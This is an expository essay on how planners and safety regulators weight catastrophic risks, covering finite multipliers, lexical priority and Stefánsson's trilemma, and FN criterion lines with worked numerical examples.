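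The multiplier matters when a government must choose between preventing catastrophes and preventing ordinary harms. Suppose it has $1 billion to spend. Safer roads would prevent one death for every $8 million, or 125 deaths. A pandemic programme would prevent one expected death for every $50 million, or 20. With k = 10, the pandemic programme scores 200 against 125 for safer roads, so the government chooses it, although it saves 105 fewer people in expectation. Any extra weight can lead to choices that save fewer people, but with a finite multiplier the government can at least state in advance that it will pay up to $80 million to prevent an expected death in a catastrophe and $8 million to prevent any other.

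The score also jumps at the threshold. With k = 10 and T = one million, 999,999 deaths count as 999,999, and one more death brings the total to 10 million. Suppose rescuers can save either one person from a disaster that would otherwise kill exactly a million, or 900,000 people from one that would otherwise kill 2 million. Saving the one person lowers the score by 9,000,001. Saving the 900,000 lowers it by 9 million, because the remaining 1.1 million deaths are still above the threshold. Rescuers who followed the formula would therefore save the one person.

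Nobody can forecast deaths that exactly, and uncertainty greatly reduces the jump's effect on the expected score. If a planner thinks the toll is equally likely to be anything from 500,000 to 1.5 million, adding one death to every possible toll raises the chance of crossing T by only one in a million and adds about 14.5 to the expected score. Of this, 5.5 is the extra death's average weight, since the outcome already has an even chance of being a catastrophe, and 9 comes from the higher chance of crossing T.

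A planner could also remove the jump by applying k only to deaths beyond the first million. A disaster with 2 million deaths would then score 11 million, or 5.5 per death, while one that killed all 8 billion people would score almost 10 per death. Because the average weight per death rises with the death toll, the weight is not fixed, and the planner no longer ranks catastrophes by expected deaths alone.

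### Absolute priority, step by step

The larger the multiplier k, the larger the ordinary benefit needed to justify a given risk of catastrophe. Absolute priority is the limiting case, but setting k to infinity is a bad way to reach it. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) describes a doctor choosing among three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but they have a 20%, a 1% and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing the patient. If a death is infinitely bad, each drug has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor may prescribe any of them.

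The philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches (2021) and Daniel Steel and Bartha (2023) avoid this result by using two utility functions. They were looking for an exact version of the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that governments should act against serious threats before the science is settled. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out their model, which works as follows:

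1. The first utility function, u₁, is −1 if an outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not.
2. The second, u₂, measures the outcome's ordinary costs and benefits.
3. The planner works out the expected value of each function for every option. Because u₁ is only ever −1 or 0, its expected value, EU₁, is minus the probability of catastrophe.
4. The planner chooses the option with the highest EU₁, and compares the expected values of u₂ (EU₂) only if options tie on EU₁.

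Philosophers call this priority lexical because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The doctor's three drugs now have an EU₁ of −0.2, −0.01 and −0.00000001, so the doctor must prescribe the safest.

The following invented example uses both functions. A council is choosing between a high dam, a low dam and no dam. There is a 0.1% chance of an extreme flood, which would destroy a high dam and kill 2,000 people. The council counts 1,000 deaths or more as a catastrophe. Each pair in the table gives u₁ and then u₂ in millions of dollars, and u₂ excludes the value of the 2,000 lives.

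| Option | Extreme flood (0.1%) | No extreme flood (99.9%) | EU₁ | EU₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High dam | (−1, −50) | (0, 100) | −0.001 | 99.85 |
| Low dam | (0, 20) | (0, 60) | 0 | 59.96 |
| No dam | (0, −10) | (0, 0) | 0 | −0.01 |

The high dam has the lowest EU₁, so the council rejects it. The other two options tie at 0, and the low dam wins on ordinary benefits. The high dam would lose even if it brought a million times as much money.

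A planner using ordinary cost-benefit analysis would build the high dam. At $8 million per life, 2,000 deaths cost $16 billion, so a 0.1% chance of them has an expected cost of $16 million, much less than the extra benefit of about $40 million. A multiplier of 10 raises the expected cost to $160 million and reverses the decision, so at these odds it leads to the same choice as absolute priority. If the chance of the flood were one in a million, the weighted cost would be only $160,000, and the planner with the multiplier would build the high dam while the council would still refuse.

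### The axiom the model gives up

Absolute priority violates continuity, one of the axioms about preferences in expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if someone prefers C to B and B to A, there is some probability λ (lambda) at which they are indifferent between getting B for certain and taking a gamble that gives C with probability λ and A otherwise (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2023, *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*). Suppose a council is choosing between a high dam and a low one. Let C be a high dam that stands, B a low dam, and A a high dam that collapses and kills 2,000 people. Continuity requires some chance of collapse at which the council would find the two dams equally good. Under absolute priority there is no such chance, because the council prefers the high dam if it is certain to stand and the low dam if there is any chance that the high one will collapse.

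The model keeps the other axioms. Options still have a complete and consistent ranking, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble does not change which is better. Smith notes that preferences meeting these conditions but not continuity can still be represented by an ordered list of utilities. Economists had developed such theories long before anyone applied them to precaution, and *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) describes several versions. If no possible outcome is catastrophic, every option ties on EU₁ and the model reduces to ordinary expected utility.

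So absolute priority is not simply muddled, and the dispute is about whether good judgment requires continuity. One reason to drop continuity is that many people think no small benefit could justify a gamble on something terrible, whatever the odds. Yet in Smith's example, the same people will drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, although the drive could kill somebody. This suggests that when they say "whatever the odds", they are picturing odds large enough to notice.

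### Several catastrophes at once

Giving every catastrophe the same value, −1, has odd results when there are several to prevent. In Steel and Bartha's more general version, as Stefánsson reports it, catastrophes that can occur together are equally bad, and the planner minimises the expected number of them. Suppose a health agency can either cut the chance of a pandemic that kills 2 million people from 2% to 1%, or cut the chance of one that kills 2 billion from 1% to 0.5%. The first measure lowers the expected number of catastrophes by 0.01 and the second by 0.005, so an agency following this rule chooses the first. That prevents 20,000 expected deaths, while the second measure would prevent 10 million. An agency using a finite multiplier would choose the second.

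Absolute priority also leaves no money for ordinary purposes as long as another dollar can lower the expected number of catastrophes by any amount. Steel and Bartha are concerned with long-run risk, so a government could still pay for schools, but only on the grounds that an educated population is better at preventing catastrophes.

A catastrophe can be treated as "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. For terminal catastrophes, the planner minimises the chance that at least one occurs, since a second would add nothing. For survivable ones, the planner minimises the expected number. These two rules can disagree. Suppose one policy leaves two independent 30% risks of catastrophe, and another leaves a single 55% risk. The first policy has a higher expected number of catastrophes (0.6 against 0.55) but a lower chance of at least one (51% against 55%).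 The planner should choose the second policy if the catastrophes are survivable and the first if they are terminal.

Steel and Bartha also mention two ways to make some catastrophes worse than others, and Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne work them out for a dispute about blood donation. Health authorities have barred men who have sex with men from giving blood because of a higher rate of HIV, which tests cannot detect in the first days after infection. Somebody might regard both infecting a recipient and discriminating against these men as catastrophes. If they put infection on a higher level, they must keep the ban whenever there is any chance of infection. If they put discrimination higher, they must lift the ban however likely infection is. If they think the two are comparable, they can put both on one level, scoring infection at −1 and the ban at some other number, −α. They should then lift the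 ban when the probability of infection is below α. (This α is a score for one harm, not the exponent in a magnitude-based weight.)

The same choice arises for extinction. A planner who gives preventing extinction absolute priority over preventing other catastrophes will accept any number of million-death disasters in exchange for the smallest cut in the chance of extinction. A planner who puts extinction on the same level as other catastrophes, and scores each by its deaths, will rank them by expected deaths, as under the finite multiplier. This planner still gives preventing any catastrophe absolute priority over ordinary goods.

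### The defence from practice

Bartha, DesRoches and Steel mainly argue, according to Stefánsson, that the model captures how people actually reason about precaution and that it works in practice. They do not rest their case on the claim that catastrophes really are beyond all trade-offs, which Stefánsson finds very hard to believe. Officials often cannot quantify the probability or severity of a catastrophe, but they may still know which policy makes it less likely, which is all the model requires. Steel and Bartha call it a "sufficiently good approximation" that is likely to do better than a model that requires precise probabilities. Stefánsson grants that they may well be right about many important decisions.

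Absolute priority is a good approximation only in some conditions. In the dam example, it agrees with a multiplier of 10 when the flood has a 0.1% chance but not when the chance is one in a million. A council that uses absolute priority as a shortcut therefore needs at least a rough idea of the probability to know whether the shortcut is safe. That is much less than a full cost-benefit analysis requires, but more than knowing which dam is safer.

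Stewart (2025) proves in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that people who defend precaution as a decision rule cannot consistently keep the rule while allowing exceptions when the benefits are large enough. In an earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson observed that most of these defenders do accept some trade-offs, because they don't want to be absolutists.

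Stewart's version of the rule covers pairs of options that could each lead to one catastrophic outcome, where neither catastrophe is preferable to the other and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, it is unacceptable. The trade-off condition is that the more dangerous option is acceptable in at least one such pair, which directly contradicts the rule. The proof is interesting because it assumes little else. It does not require that people can compare every pair of outcomes, so a defender of precaution cannot avoid the contradiction by calling mass death and economic gain incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

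The proof refutes neither absolute priority, whose supporters reject every trade-off, nor a finite multiplier, whose supporters reject the rule. Stewart explores another way to keep some precaution, in which the planner considers trade-offs first. The planner keeps every option that has the highest expected utility on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a cautious rule only to choose among those. If the engineers' estimates of the flood ran from one in a million to 1%, both dams would pass the first stage, and the planner would use the cautious rule to choose the low one. If no reasonable estimate were above one in 10,000, only the high dam would pass, so the planner wouldn't need the cautious rule. This method gives catastrophes no extra weight when the probabilities are known.

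### One more patient in intensive care

Stefánsson's main objection to absolute priority concerns harms that come in degrees. Suppose that early in a pandemic, a government is deciding whether to lock down, and it counts 5,000 patients needing intensive care as a catastrophe. Its economists agree that staying open would bring a large gain, and its health experts agree that at most 4,999 patients would need intensive care. The government decides that the gain is worth it. Then another health expert, well known for being contrary, predicts 5,000. Nobody trusts this expert much, but the prediction might be right. Under absolute priority, no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

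Stefánsson objects that a threshold gives too much weight to a small difference in harm. If some gain can justify risking 4,999 patients but no gain can justify risking 5,000, then the difference between the two outcomes must be enormous, yet it is trivial for society as a whole. This objection is separate from the concern that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, which is true but isn't what troubles him.

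Perhaps the line marks the point at which intensive care is full. If there are 4,999 beds, the 5,000th patient would force doctors to decide whom to turn away. Stefánsson agrees that this would be tragic, but only one patient would go without a bed, and each patient's chance of being that one would average 1 in 5,000. That could justify large sacrifices to stay below capacity, but hardly unlimited ones.

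Another response is that every death is a catastrophe, so there is no need for a line between 4,999 and 5,000 deaths. Steel and Bartha suggest something like this when they discuss which COVID-19 patients should get treatment first. The staff of a small hospital unit may see things this way, but a government that adopted this view could never accept a higher risk of a single death for any economic benefit, so it would have to close the roads.

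It also doesn't help to let the badness of each additional patient rise gradually towards infinity as the number nears 5,000. Adding the 4,999th patient would be extremely bad, but a large enough gain could still outweigh the risk of it, while no gain could outweigh the risk of adding the 5,000th.

Stefánsson shows that the natural response, making the threshold vague, leads to a choice cycle. In such a cycle, a government prefers each policy in a series to the one before it, but also prefers the first to the last. If the threshold is vague, one more patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe, just as one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not. A government could face a long series of policies, each with one more patient and a larger economic gain than the last. Because one patient never makes the difference, the gain at each step can be large enough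 to make the next policy better. But the series eventually reaches a policy that is clearly catastrophic, and absolute priority requires the government to prefer the first policy to that one, whatever the accumulated gain.

One could reply that for certain pairs in the middle of the row, there is no fact about which policy is better. But the government still has to act. If it may choose either policy in such a pair, its choices can form a cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option. If it is also unclear what it may choose, the same question arises again. The trilemma is therefore that a sharp threshold makes one patient decisive, while a vague one leads to either cycles or paralysis. Cycles are especially awkward for Bartha and DesRoches, who presented their model as an answer to the charge that precaution is incoherent.

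Stefánsson admits that the example depends on unrealistically exact predictions. Making the predictions uncertain softened the jump in the finite multiplier, but it does not solve the problem for absolute priority. If the number of patients could fall anywhere in a wide range, each additional patient slightly raises the chance of reaching 5,000, and absolute priority makes any rise decisive. Almost every policy will have some chance of catastrophe, and hardly any two will have exactly the same chance. The government would therefore choose whichever lockdown made 5,000 patients least likely, whatever its economic cost.

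### Whether extinction is different

Extinction looks like the best case for absolute priority because it does not seem to come in degrees. Either some people are left or nobody is. Stefánsson grants that extinction and near-extinction may differ in kind. If they do, the trilemma about numbers of patients does not apply.

A referee for Stefánsson's paper questioned whether even extinction is binary. If what matters is the total number of people who will ever live, an earlier extinction makes that total smaller, so losing humanity now and losing it in a thousand years differ greatly in how bad they are. It can also be unclear whether a disaster with survivors should count as extinction. If 50 people were left on separate islands, humanity would not yet be extinct, but it probably soon would be. A planner can still treat the outcome as binary by asking how likely each number of survivors is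 to recover.

The probability of extinction does come in degrees, however, so the trilemma returns. A planner who gives extinction absolute priority must reject a project that is even slightly more likely than another to cause extinction, whatever its benefits. Critics of a particle collider once demanded this because of a far-fetched theory. The planner could ignore such theories by treating risks below some threshold as negligible, but that threshold is another line that can be sharp or vague, like the first. As Stefánsson notes, such a planner in effect follows a rule that Nick Bostrom calls maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe.

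Extinction could differ in kind from smaller harms and still be only finitely bad. The philosopher John Broome, whom Stefánsson cites, argues that there must be a finite limit to how bad anything on Earth can be, since humanity is a finite species on a finite planet. If that is right, a planner can give extinction special weight by setting T at the whole population and choosing a very large k. Someone who thinks extinction differs in kind should want a jump at that point, even though a jump at a million deaths looked absurd.

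Smith gives the most careful defence of absolute priority, though without endorsing it. The usual example is that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one death. Smith gives each outcome a list of utilities, with deaths first and headaches second, so that one death is (−1, 0), two deaths are (−2, 0) and a thousand headaches are (0, −1,000). The idea is that headaches don't count until people have taken appropriate precautions against death, not that a death is infinitely worse than a headache. Smith allows that precautions can be appropriate even if a negligible risk remains.

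This arrangement improves on assigning −1 to every catastrophe, since two deaths are now worse than one. It also avoids the problem of the 5,000th patient, because each death counts the same and there is no threshold. But it gives every death priority over every ordinary good, which would require closing the roads unless the risk of dying on them counts as negligible. Anyone who wants only mass death to have priority has to say how many deaths that takes, and then faces the same problem as Stefánsson's government with its 5,000 patients.

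Smith also mentions a way to get priority without giving up continuity. Suppose one headache has a disutility of 1, two together 1.5, three 1.75, and so on. The total never reaches 2, so a death with a disutility of 2 is worse than any number of headaches. Smith objects that the later victims' headaches count for almost nothing. The objection has less force against economic gains, because extra money really does matter less to people who already have plenty. Suppose that all the ordinary benefits a project could bring are worth at most 100 units, and a catastrophe has a disutility of 1,000. No benefit could then justify a risk of catastrophe above 10%, but a large enough benefit could justify a smaller risk. This has much of the appeal of absolute priority, but a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe no longer overrides every other consideration.

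### Which objections also apply to the finite multiplier

The finite multiplier also has a sharp line, and making it vague can cause the same kind of cycle. Suppose T is around a million deaths, k is 10, and a planner insists that no single death ever takes an outcome over the line. The planner considers a series of policies running from 500,000 deaths to 1.5 million, each with one more death than the one before. At $8 million per life, one more death costs at most $80 million, even in a catastrophe, so the planner accepts each step for a gain of $81 million. A million steps bring in $81 trillion. But the first policy scores 500,000 and the last scores 15 million, a difference of $116 trillion at $8 million a point, so the planner prefers the first policy to the last. In accepting the steps, the planner never counted the cost of crossing the line, because the planner denied that any single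 step crossed it.

With a finite multiplier, though, there is a simple remedy, which is to raise the weight gradually from 1 at 500,000 deaths to 10 at 1.5 million. Each further death in that range then adds between 5.5 and 23.5 to the score, and these additions sum to the total increase across the range. The cycle disappears, and no single death adds millions to the score. The drawback is that the weight depends on the size of the disaster, though only within this range. Absolute priority has no similar remedy, because there is no gradual change from a harm that some benefit could outweigh to one that no benefit could outweigh.

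The planner can always reach a decision, because it scores every option and can choose the one with the lowest weighted harm. Very small risks count in proportion to their probability, so a dissenting expert whom nobody trusts only slightly affects the decision.

But the planner has to pick a value for k, which supporters of absolute priority don't. One way to test a value is to work out how much it would commit a government to pay. With k = 10, the United States should be willing to pay up to about a fifth of a year's output for Shulman and Thornley's 0.1-point cut in risk. With k = 1,000, it should be willing to pay up to about 20 years' output. A multiplier that large is finite, but a government could no more act on it than on absolute priority.

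## Weights that grow with the number of deaths

A planner who doesn't want to choose where extra weight begins can let the weight rise from the first death. Engineers who regulate chemical plants, dams and nuclear reactors have used such rules for decades. Their rules deal with accidents that kill tens or thousands of people, not billions. But the engineers had to make them exact enough to license a factory, and they ran into problems that affect growing weights at any scale.

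### The frequency-number diagram

Their main tool is the frequency-number (FN) diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F(N), the number of accidents expected each year that kill at least N people. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the value by ten. The British nuclear engineer F. R. Farmer drew an early version. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, credits him with building a form of risk aversion into it from the start.

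Suppose a chemical plant has two possible accidents. A fire that would kill 10 people has a frequency of 1 in 2,000 a year, and a gas release that would kill 100 has a frequency of 1 in 20,000 a year. Only the gas release kills 100 or more, so F(100) is 0.00005. Both accidents kill at least 10, so F(10) is 0.0005 + 0.00005, or 0.00055.

A regulator then draws a criterion line on the diagram, and the plant's curve must stay on or below it. In symbols, for every N,

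F(N) × N^γ ≤ C

On logarithmic axes, the line is straight with a slope of −γ (gamma), and the constant C sets its height.

For a plant with only one possible accident, F(N) × N is the expected deaths per year. A slope of −1 therefore puts the same limit on expected deaths whether the accident would kill 10 people or 1,000. With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer, so the limit on expected deaths falls to a tenth. The steeper slope expresses catastrophe aversion, and TU Delft's *Safety Standards* attributes it to the public's aversion to large death tolls. Risktec's *Societal risk criteria* notes that a steep line also favours designs that can't kill many people at once.

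### What regulators have required

For industrial sites, the Netherlands used a squared rule in which F(N) × N² should stay below 0.001 for accidents with 10 deaths or more. Britain's criterion is a single point. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the country's workplace safety regulator, set it out in HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, where an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. In HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, officials ran a line with a slope of −1 through that point. The two lines allow the following yearly frequencies:

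| Deaths, N or more | British line (slope −1) | Dutch line (slope −2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

The invented plant passes in Britain, where the limit is 0.01, because F(10) × 10 is 0.0055 and F(100) × 100 is 0.005. It fails in the Netherlands, where F(100) × 100² is 0.5, or 500 times the limit. This comparison slightly overstates how lenient the British line is, because a British operator below the line must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

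Nobody meant these lines for extinction, but extending them to 8 billion deaths shows how much the slope affects the allowed frequency. The British line would allow one such event in 800 billion years, and the Dutch line one in 64 sextillion years (64 followed by 21 zeros). No engineer could show that anything met the Dutch limit.

Both rules are less influential than they were. Dutch municipalities could exceed the squared line if they gave reasons, and since the Environment and Planning Act took effect in January 2024, planners have started instead from "attention areas" around hazardous sites. HSE has withdrawn the guidance that extended the British point into a line. Its officials had already largely abandoned scale aversion, their term for extra weight on large accidents. They wrote that research had cast doubt on it, and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths.

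British nuclear sites have a stricter standard. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's current principles, the chance of an accident that kills 100 or more people, including later deaths from radiation, should be below 1 in 100,000 a year. That is a tenth of what the line for chemical sites allows, so the standard gives extra weight to the type of harm as well as its size. The standard may change soon. A government taskforce concluded in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks warranted, and ministers accepted all 47 of its recommendations, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The regulator's revised principles are due in December 2026, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory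 overhaul* (2026) reports that the government's clarifications of some risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

### Paying more to prevent larger accidents

Britain also still considers the size of a possible accident when deciding how much an employer must spend on safety. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an employer can refuse a practicable safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects employers to accept a higher ratio of cost to benefit when the risk to each person is higher or the possible accident is more severe. It has no formula, but its nuclear inspectors start from a ratio of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes a policy that the judgement should reflect the danger of "large numbers of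 people being killed in one go".

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At the 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death, preventing the deaths is worth 20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25, or £6,684. Preventing the injuries brings the total to £9,283. Because the consequences would be severe, HSE multiplies this by 10, so the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely.

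If size alone justified that factor, each death in a 20-death accident would count ten times as much as a death on its own, which requires an exponent of about 1.77. The same exponent would give each death in a 1,000-death accident a weight of about 200, and HSE's factor stays far below that. The factor also rises with the frequency of the accident, so an employer may have to pay more than twice as much to remove twice the risk, whereas a weight based only on size would just double the payment.

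Swiss engineers have used a more explicit "aversion factor", a multiplier on each death that rises with the size of the accident. In 1998, Hans Bohnenblust and Paul Slovic proposed combining this factor with cost-benefit analysis. As Rheinberger and Treich describe it, the analyst raises each possible death toll to a power, takes the expected value, and multiplies the result by the value of a statistical life.

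### A line, an exponent or a spread

Bohnenblust and Slovic's method scores harm directly with the magnitude-based weight N^α, whereas a criterion line only sets a limit. For a plant with one possible accident, the line limits the same score that the method calculates, because F × N^γ is the expected weighted harm when α equals γ. In *F-N Criterion lines*, Høj uses this equivalence to work out what a given slope implies about how bad each death is.

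A third approach adds a measure of spread to the expected deaths. The regulator requires that

E + κσ ≤ Θ

where E is the expected number of deaths in a year, σ (sigma) is the standard deviation, κ (kappa) is an aversion factor and Θ (theta) is the limit. The standard deviation measures how far the death toll typically strays from its average, and it is large when deaths are rare but bunched together.

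The next table applies the three methods to accidents that each cause 0.01 expected deaths a year. Each score is a multiple of the score for the smallest accident, and κ is 2.

| Accident | Line with slope −2 | Exponent α = 1.2 | Mean plus spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths, 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 deaths, 1 in 10,000 a year | 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 deaths, 1 in 100,000 a year | 100 | 2.5 | 9.9 |

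The last column is close to the square root of the first for a mathematical reason. If an accident that kills N people has a small yearly probability p, the standard deviation of yearly deaths is about N × √p, which is far larger than the expected deaths, p × N. Limiting the total is therefore nearly the same as limiting N × √p, or equivalently p × N², so this rule is close to the Dutch squared line.

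This rule has a flaw that the squared line lacks. If 100 people are certain to die, the standard deviation is zero and the score is 100. If a rescue attempt then offers a 10% chance of saving all of them together, the expected deaths fall to 90, but the standard deviation rises to 30 and the score rises to 150. Safety regulators deal with probabilities far too small for this to happen, but a rule that can count a rescue attempt as an increase in harm is a poor general account of why catastrophes are bad.

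### Evans and Verlander's objection

Criterion lines have a different defect, which appears once a plant can have accidents of several sizes. Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argued that the lines can give both unreasonable and inconsistent verdicts. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, restate the proof, which begins by measuring how intolerable a system is:

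v = the largest value, over all N, of F(N) × N^γ / C

The value v is the factor by which the regulator would have to multiply the line for the system's curve just to touch it. The system passes if v is 1 or less, and a regulator choosing between designs would take the one with the lowest v. The criterion is therefore a minimax rule, one that minimises a maximum. The verdict depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it.

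Høj shows that two systems can both be just acceptable under this test even though one has many more expected deaths than the other. If the line has a slope of −1 and C = 0.01, a system with a single possible accident that just touches the line has 0.01 expected deaths a year. For a system that touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000, expected deaths are the sum of F(N) over those values, which is 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000), or about 0.075 a year. That is about 7.5 times as many as in the first system.

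A regulator could even reject the safer system. If the first system's only possible accident kills 100 people and has a frequency of 1.1 in 10,000 a year, the system fails because its v is 1.1. The second system still passes, although it is nearly as likely to kill 100 people, can also kill 1,000, and has nearly seven times the expected deaths. People averse to catastrophe should object as much as anyone else, because with α = 1.2 the second system also has more than six times the weighted harm.

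The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines systems. Evans and Verlander require that if two systems are each just tolerable, the two together should be just tolerable against the sum of their limits. Their counterexample uses the line F(N) = 1/N:

- System 1 has 0.1 accidents a year, each with 10 deaths. Its v is 0.1 × 10 = 1.
- System 2 has 0.01 accidents a year, each with 100 deaths. Its v is 0.01 × 100 = 1.
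- Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 deaths or more, and the combined line is 2/N. At 10 deaths, the ratio is 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55, and at 100 deaths it is 0.01 × 100 / 2 = 0.5. So v is 0.55.

Two systems that are each exactly at the limit are well within it when judged as one system. The operator could then raise both accident frequencies by 80%. Each system would fail on its own, with a v of 1.8, but the pair would pass, with a v of 0.99. If the regulator instead held the pair to the original line, as it might if both were on one site, the pair would fail even at the original frequencies, with a v of 1.1.

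Evans and Verlander's alternative is to minimise expected disutility, which the regulator calculates by multiplying each accident's yearly frequency by its badness and adding the results. Because the scores add, if two systems each use up exactly their own allowance, together they use up exactly the combined allowance, whatever the exponent α. With α = 1.2, System 1 scores 1.58 and System 2 scores 2.51, and together they score 4.10 (the total is 0.01 higher than the sum because of rounding). A regulator can therefore give large accidents extra weight without a criterion line.

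One can defend the line as a screening device. Rheinberger and Treich describe regulators who first discard the options that fail and then do a cost-benefit analysis of the rest. But a regulator who wrongly discards an option never analyzes its costs and benefits, and Rheinberger and Treich think such criteria lack a good theoretical foundation. The statistician Tim Bedford has pointed out a practical weakness of expected disutility. Analysts estimate the probability of each death toll from how often accidents of that size occur, and there is hardly any data on the rarest and largest accidents. If the probabilities fall too slowly as the tolls rise, expected disutility may be infinite, a problem that the economist Martin Weitzman raised for climate change.

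Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, lists conditions that a catastrophe-averse rule might be expected to meet and finds that no rule can meet them all. This result applies to rigid rules based only on the worst case. It does not rule out an exponent on the number of deaths, because the worst case can then still be outweighed.

### Which deaths count as one event

When a regulator adds up disutility, the total depends on how deaths are grouped into accidents, but not on how accidents are grouped into systems. With α = 1.2, one accident with 1,000 deaths scores about 3,981, while ten accidents with 100 deaths each score about 2,512 in total. Splitting one event into m equal parts divides its score by m^(α − 1). Ten parts reduce the score by a factor of 1.6 if α is 1.2 and by a factor of 10 if α is 2, so grouping matters more when aversion to catastrophe is stronger.

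It isn't always clear whether deaths belong to one event or several. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. In March 2019, another crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157. Faulty readings had set off the same flight-control software in both aircraft. The weighted total is about 971 if the crashes count as two accidents, and about 1,114 if they count as one failure with 346 deaths. Stefánsson suggests grouping deaths by the decision that caused them, which would make the crashes one event because regulators had certified the software.

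A criterion line is sensitive to both kinds of grouping. Suppose two storage tanks each have a 1.5-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill 50 people. Each tank is below the British limit of 1 in 5,000, but together they exceed it, so an owner might gain by registering them as separate sites. The effect is larger across a whole country. HSE once estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites exceeded the limit. Even if all 50 had been exactly at the limit, their combined risk would have been about one such accident per century.

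The best way to decide which deaths to group together is to ask what the extra weight stands for. If it stands for overwhelmed hospitals, deaths in the same region and the same few weeks belong together, whatever caused them. If it stands for the loss of a country's skilled people, deaths over several years may belong together, because training replacements takes that long. If a planner can't give a reason to draw the boundary in one place rather than another, the weight probably doesn't stand for anything. Grouping is less of a problem for extinction than for most harms, but it still affects the result. If 8 billion people died in 80 disasters of 100 million each, counting the disasters separately would give each death a weight of about 40, instead of 96 if they were counted as one.

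### Choosing the exponent

Public opinion is little help in choosing α, since most surveys point to an exponent below 1. Momal instead tried to estimate the aversion of a panel of nuclear safety professionals. Their greater knowledge of accidents doesn't make them authorities on how bad a death is, and they may give extra weight to the kind of accident that would end their careers. Risktec notes that regulators' criteria vary especially widely. The slope of a regulator's line often reflects what an industry could achieve when the line was drawn.

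A planner can at least test a proposed exponent by converting it into money. Høj did this with a value of 7 million Swiss francs for the death in an accident that kills one person. The table shows how many millions of francs a regulator would have to be willing to pay to prevent each death in accidents of different sizes. The column for α = 1.2 extends Høj's arithmetic.

| Deaths in the accident | α = 1 | α = 1.2 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
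|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 7 | 11 | 70 | 700 |
| 100 | 7 | 18 | 700 | 70,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 28 | 7,000 | 7,000,000 |

With α = 2, the slope of the Dutch line, an accident that killed 1,000 people would do nearly 7 trillion francs of harm on top of the 7 billion for the deaths themselves. With α = 3, the extra harm would be about 7,000 trillion francs, while Høj put the world's yearly output at less than 100 trillion. Accidents on this scale have happened, and their indirect costs were far smaller. With α = 1.2, the extra harm would be about 21 billion francs, which is at least conceivable for an industrial disaster. Høj recommends that analysts model the indirect consequences of large accidents directly instead of including them in the slope.

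One can also choose a weight that seems right and solve for α. Counting each death in a 1,000-death accident double requires an α of about 1.10. Counting each death ten times when 200 million people die requires about 1.12. But an α of about 1.12 also gives each death in a 200-death plane crash a weight of almost 1.9. If the reason for the extra weight is that civilisation might not survive the loss of 200 million people, that reason doesn't apply to a plane crash.

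A single power of N cannot avoid this, because it rises by the same proportion for every tenfold increase in deaths. The planner could instead keep the weight at 1 up to some number of deaths, N₀, and let it rise as (N/N₀)^(α − 1) from there. With N₀ at one million and α at 1.2, deaths in a plane crash get no extra weight, 200 million deaths get a weight of 2.9 each, and 8 billion get 6.0 each. The score doesn't jump at N₀, as it does with a fixed weight, so the exact choice of N₀ matters much less than the choice of T did. But this brings back a threshold, which the growing weight was supposed to make unnecessary.

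### Capping the weight

The weight also has to stop rising at some point, or it leads to sums no government could pay. At $8 million per life, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth $64 billion without extra weight. It is worth about $6.1 trillion with α = 1.2, and more than $500 quintillion with α = 2. Nobody has evidence for the value of α at that scale. The exponents come from accidents with at most a few thousand deaths, and applying them to 8 billion deaths assumes that the same curve holds across another six powers of ten.

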